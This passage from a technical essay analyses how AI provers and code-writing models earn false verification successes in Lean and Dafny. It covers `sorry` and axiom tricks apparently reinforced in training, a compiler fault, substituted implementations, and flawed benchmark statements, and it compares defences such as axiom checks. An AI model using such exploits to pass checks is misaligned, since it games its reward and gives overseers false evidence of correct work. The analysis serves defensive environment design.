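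The evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model this trick is circumstantial but fairly strong. Ren and colleagues give no figures on how often the trick appeared during training, but the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` frequently and the large one did not. Vamshi and Yang also ran the same checks on two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and a version of Kimina-Prover, and found no successful proof that depended on `sorryAx`. If the training environment had the same fault as the evaluation, every successful use of the trick would have earned full reward. *LeanTree* (2025), a proof-search environment, offers a similar explanation and bans `apply?` by default.

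### Other ways to assume the answer

A problem file can itself introduce an unproved assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that Lean adds a statement ending in `sorry` to its environment as if someone had proved it. If a model's proof goes in the same environment under a different name, it can cite the original statement. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without making it available to later proofs.

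Some problem files go further and declare axioms. Their checker found 199 axioms in its copy of ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. If a file contains `axiom h : P`, then `h` alone is a complete proof of P. The audit by Ma and colleagues permits anything the task's author wrote, so it would accept this proof, whereas a check that compares the proof's axioms with the standard three would reject it.

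The tactic `native_decide` adds a less obvious assumption. It settles a question by compiling a program and running it, which requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed how this trust can fail. The security firm found a string-slicing function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` could prove that it was not. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from this contradiction.

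The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It was again outside the kernel, and `#print axioms` showed an extra axiom for `native_decide`, so a check that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A prover that makes millions of attempts in training could probably find similar faults, and reinforcement learning would reward it for continuing to use them.

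Lean's developers and users have built tools that test the second and third premises together. One, Comparator, takes a file with the original theorem, a file with the submission, the names of the theorems to compare and a list of permitted axioms. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, it can also run a second kernel, so both kernels would have to accept a proof. Another script on Reservoir compares the compiled versions of the two files. Comparing compiled versions matters because Lean lets users change its syntax. As Morrison noted in Zhu's thread, a few lines can turn the word `theorem` into a command that does nothing. The compiled file would then lack the theorem even though its text was intact.

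### Theorems that say the wrong thing

None of these tools tests the fourth premise, that the formal statement matches its intended meaning. According to Lean's reference manual, validating a proof is meaningful only if this premise holds. Most training and benchmark statements are translated from problems written in ordinary language, and language models now produce many of the translations.

An early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, contained a mistake that is easy to overlook. One problem concerns an infinite word, made of the letters *a* and *b*, with *minimal* period *N*. The Lean translation assumed that *N* is a period and that no smaller natural number is. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period and the assumptions contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's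 proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. The statement is like a Dafny contract with `requires false`, except that a person or model wrote it by accident and the prover had no part in it. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement.

Mistakes can also make a theorem impossible to prove. One miniF2F problem says that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A misplaced bracket turned the left-hand side into

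$$\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 2k\Big) + 1 \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (2k+1).$$

For *n* = 2 the faulty version claims that 3 = 4. Ren and colleagues corrected it before training.

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger and harder to prove, not weaker and easier as Ammanamanchi and colleagues say. A hypothesis works like a precondition, so without it the theorem has to hold in more cases. Their own example, from CombiBench, takes 997 points in the plane and asks for a proof that the segments between them have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The translation did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the translated theorem is false. Omitting part of the conclusion does make a theorem easier, as when a problem asks for an inequality and the case of equality but the translation keeps only the inequality.

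Their automated checks covered 13 released versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults with machine-checked evidence. ProverBench accounts for 208, largely because of its axioms. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 across 5,560 problems. Many versions overlap, so these figures count some problems several times. They also leave out mistranslations that a program cannot detect as false, vacuous or otherwise faulty. When asked to look for the rest, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors in 92 problems with known labels, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

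Faulty statements make provers' scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek's 7B model solved 3 of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover solved 2. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates.

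A proof can be the first sign that a formal statement is weaker than intended. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, but nobody had noticed until a trivial proof appeared. Tan's model did something very similar with the cowbell task.

Theorem proving also becomes more like writing verified programs when a problem asks for an answer. One Olympiad problem defines a function *f* and asks for the value of *f*(4, 1981). The model only has to prove the value if the statement already contains it, but a model that must supply the value could write "*f*(4, 1981)" and prove the equation in one step, much as a model writing Dafny can call a helper function that already computes the result. CombiBench has a setting that avoids this by including the answer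 in the statement.

### One sorting task in two languages

The sorting contract used throughout can be written in Lean as a property of a function:

```
def Sorts (f : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ a, (f a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f a).Perm a

def sort (a : List Int) : List Int :=
  sorry                          -- the model writes the program

theorem sort_correct : Sorts sort := by
  sorry                          -- the model writes the proof
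```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means no element is larger than a later one, and `Perm` means the output is a permutation of the input. Suppose the environment freezes the definition of `Sorts` and the statement of `sort_correct`, and that in the Dafny version it freezes the predicate `Ordered` and the contract of `Sort`, including the termination requirement. In both versions, the model writes the program and its proof. The table shows the ways a false success is still possible.

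| Route | Lean | Dafny |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the contract or its definitions | Closed | Closed |
| Loop forever instead of sorting | Closed | Closed |
| Assume the conclusion | Open, but the axiom list exposes it | Open, and a scan has to recognise the construct |
| Prove one program and run another | Open | Open |
| Exploit a fault in the tools | Open, mainly outside the kernel | Open, in the translation and solver as well |
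| Exploit a clause the author left out | Open | Open |

Freezing the statement blocks the same two exploits in both languages, as long as the environment checks what the tool reads and not just the text. Lean has a clear advantage in detecting assumed conclusions, because one command would expose a proof replaced with `sorry`, an added axiom, or an imported false lemma.

That advantage doesn't extend to the code that runs. Lean's kernel checks facts about the logical definition of `sort`, while the computer runs what the compiler makes of it. The `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiler use a different function in place of the defined one. A model could define a correct `sort`, prove it correct, and attach a function that returns an empty list. `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual, because the theorem about the logical definition is true. Dafny has a similar gap with methods marked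 `{:extern}`, whose code the verifier doesn't check. This gap doesn't affect theorems in pure mathematics, since nobody runs a proof. But even without `native_decide`, the fault that Trail of Bits found could make a verified program that uses the string function return the wrong string despite having a valid proof.

A model could also exploit `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's three standard axioms, which selects an object that has been proved to exist without giving a way to compute it. The model could prove that every list has a sorted arrangement and define `sort` as whichever arrangement the axiom selects. The theorem would hold using only permitted axioms, but the program could not run. Compiling `sort` and testing it on a few lists would expose both this trick and the substituted function.

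In the last row of the table the two languages are equal. Suppose the author forgets the permutation clause, so `Sorts` requires only that the output be in order. The following Lean solution then passes:

```
def sort (a : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sort_correct : Sorts sort := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

If the contract is wrong, the kernel still accepts a proof of it, and so would a second kernel. Freezing the statement also prevents a model that detects the mistake from correcting it.

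As in annotation repair, the gap does less harm if the author also supplies a correct program and asks only for the proof. Most theorem proving resembles this version of the task, because a mathematician who wants to know whether a statement is true can accept any valid proof. When the model also writes the program, the programmer cares which program it chooses, but a loose contract leaves that choice to the model.

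### Verified programming in Lean

VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks for verified programming, use Lean, but the model may have to write the specification itself. In VERINA, a model may have to produce the code, the specification or the proof, separately or in combination. In CLEVER, the model first writes a specification from a description in words, without seeing the reference specification, and then has to prove that the two are equivalent.

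Requiring an equivalence proof rules out specifications that are too weak, such as one that is always true, and ones that are too strong, such as one no program can meet. Since Lean's kernel checks the proof, the model also can't pass by finding a gap in a set of tests. But the proof only shows that a specification matches the reference, and the reference can be wrong. The CLEVER task about sorting a list and removing duplicates had a reference that accepted the empty list for every input. A model that wrote the correct specification could not have proved it equivalent to the faulty reference, so the benchmark would have marked the model wrong.

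Writing a good reference is hard even for experts. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a recent result in advanced mathematics, in which a team of mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of one key theorem into Lean. Mathematicians can draw on a large library of shared definitions, but a specification for a particular program often needs definitions that nobody has used before, so there are fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake.

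### How much the tools account for

Lean's design helps mainly with the first and third premises. The kernel rechecks every inference, and the axiom list shows what a proof assumed. If the AlphaVerus loop had produced Lean proofs and kept only those that used the standard axioms, no counterpart of `assume (false)` could have spread through the examples. But a training environment has to use these features to benefit from them, and the environment in the DeepSeek case ran on Lean without confirming that the theorem existed.

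Whether the second premise holds depends more on the environment than on the language. A Dafny template with a fixed contract, parsed after assembly, protects the statement about as well as a Lean challenge file does. Theorem proving had this protection by default because mathematical problems come with a statement, whereas early systems for verified code often let the model return the whole file.

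The fourth premise depends on who writes the statement and how carefully. Bursuc and colleagues' Lean tasks allow a rough comparison within one tool. GPT-5's success rate on FVAPPS, whose specifications were unvalidated, was about twice its rate on the other tasks. Some of that gap may reflect easier problems, but the kernel was the same for both sets. Tan's cowbell task in Dafny supports the same point. Translating its contract into Lean would make assumptions easier to catch, but Lean's kernel would still accept 0, as Dafny did.
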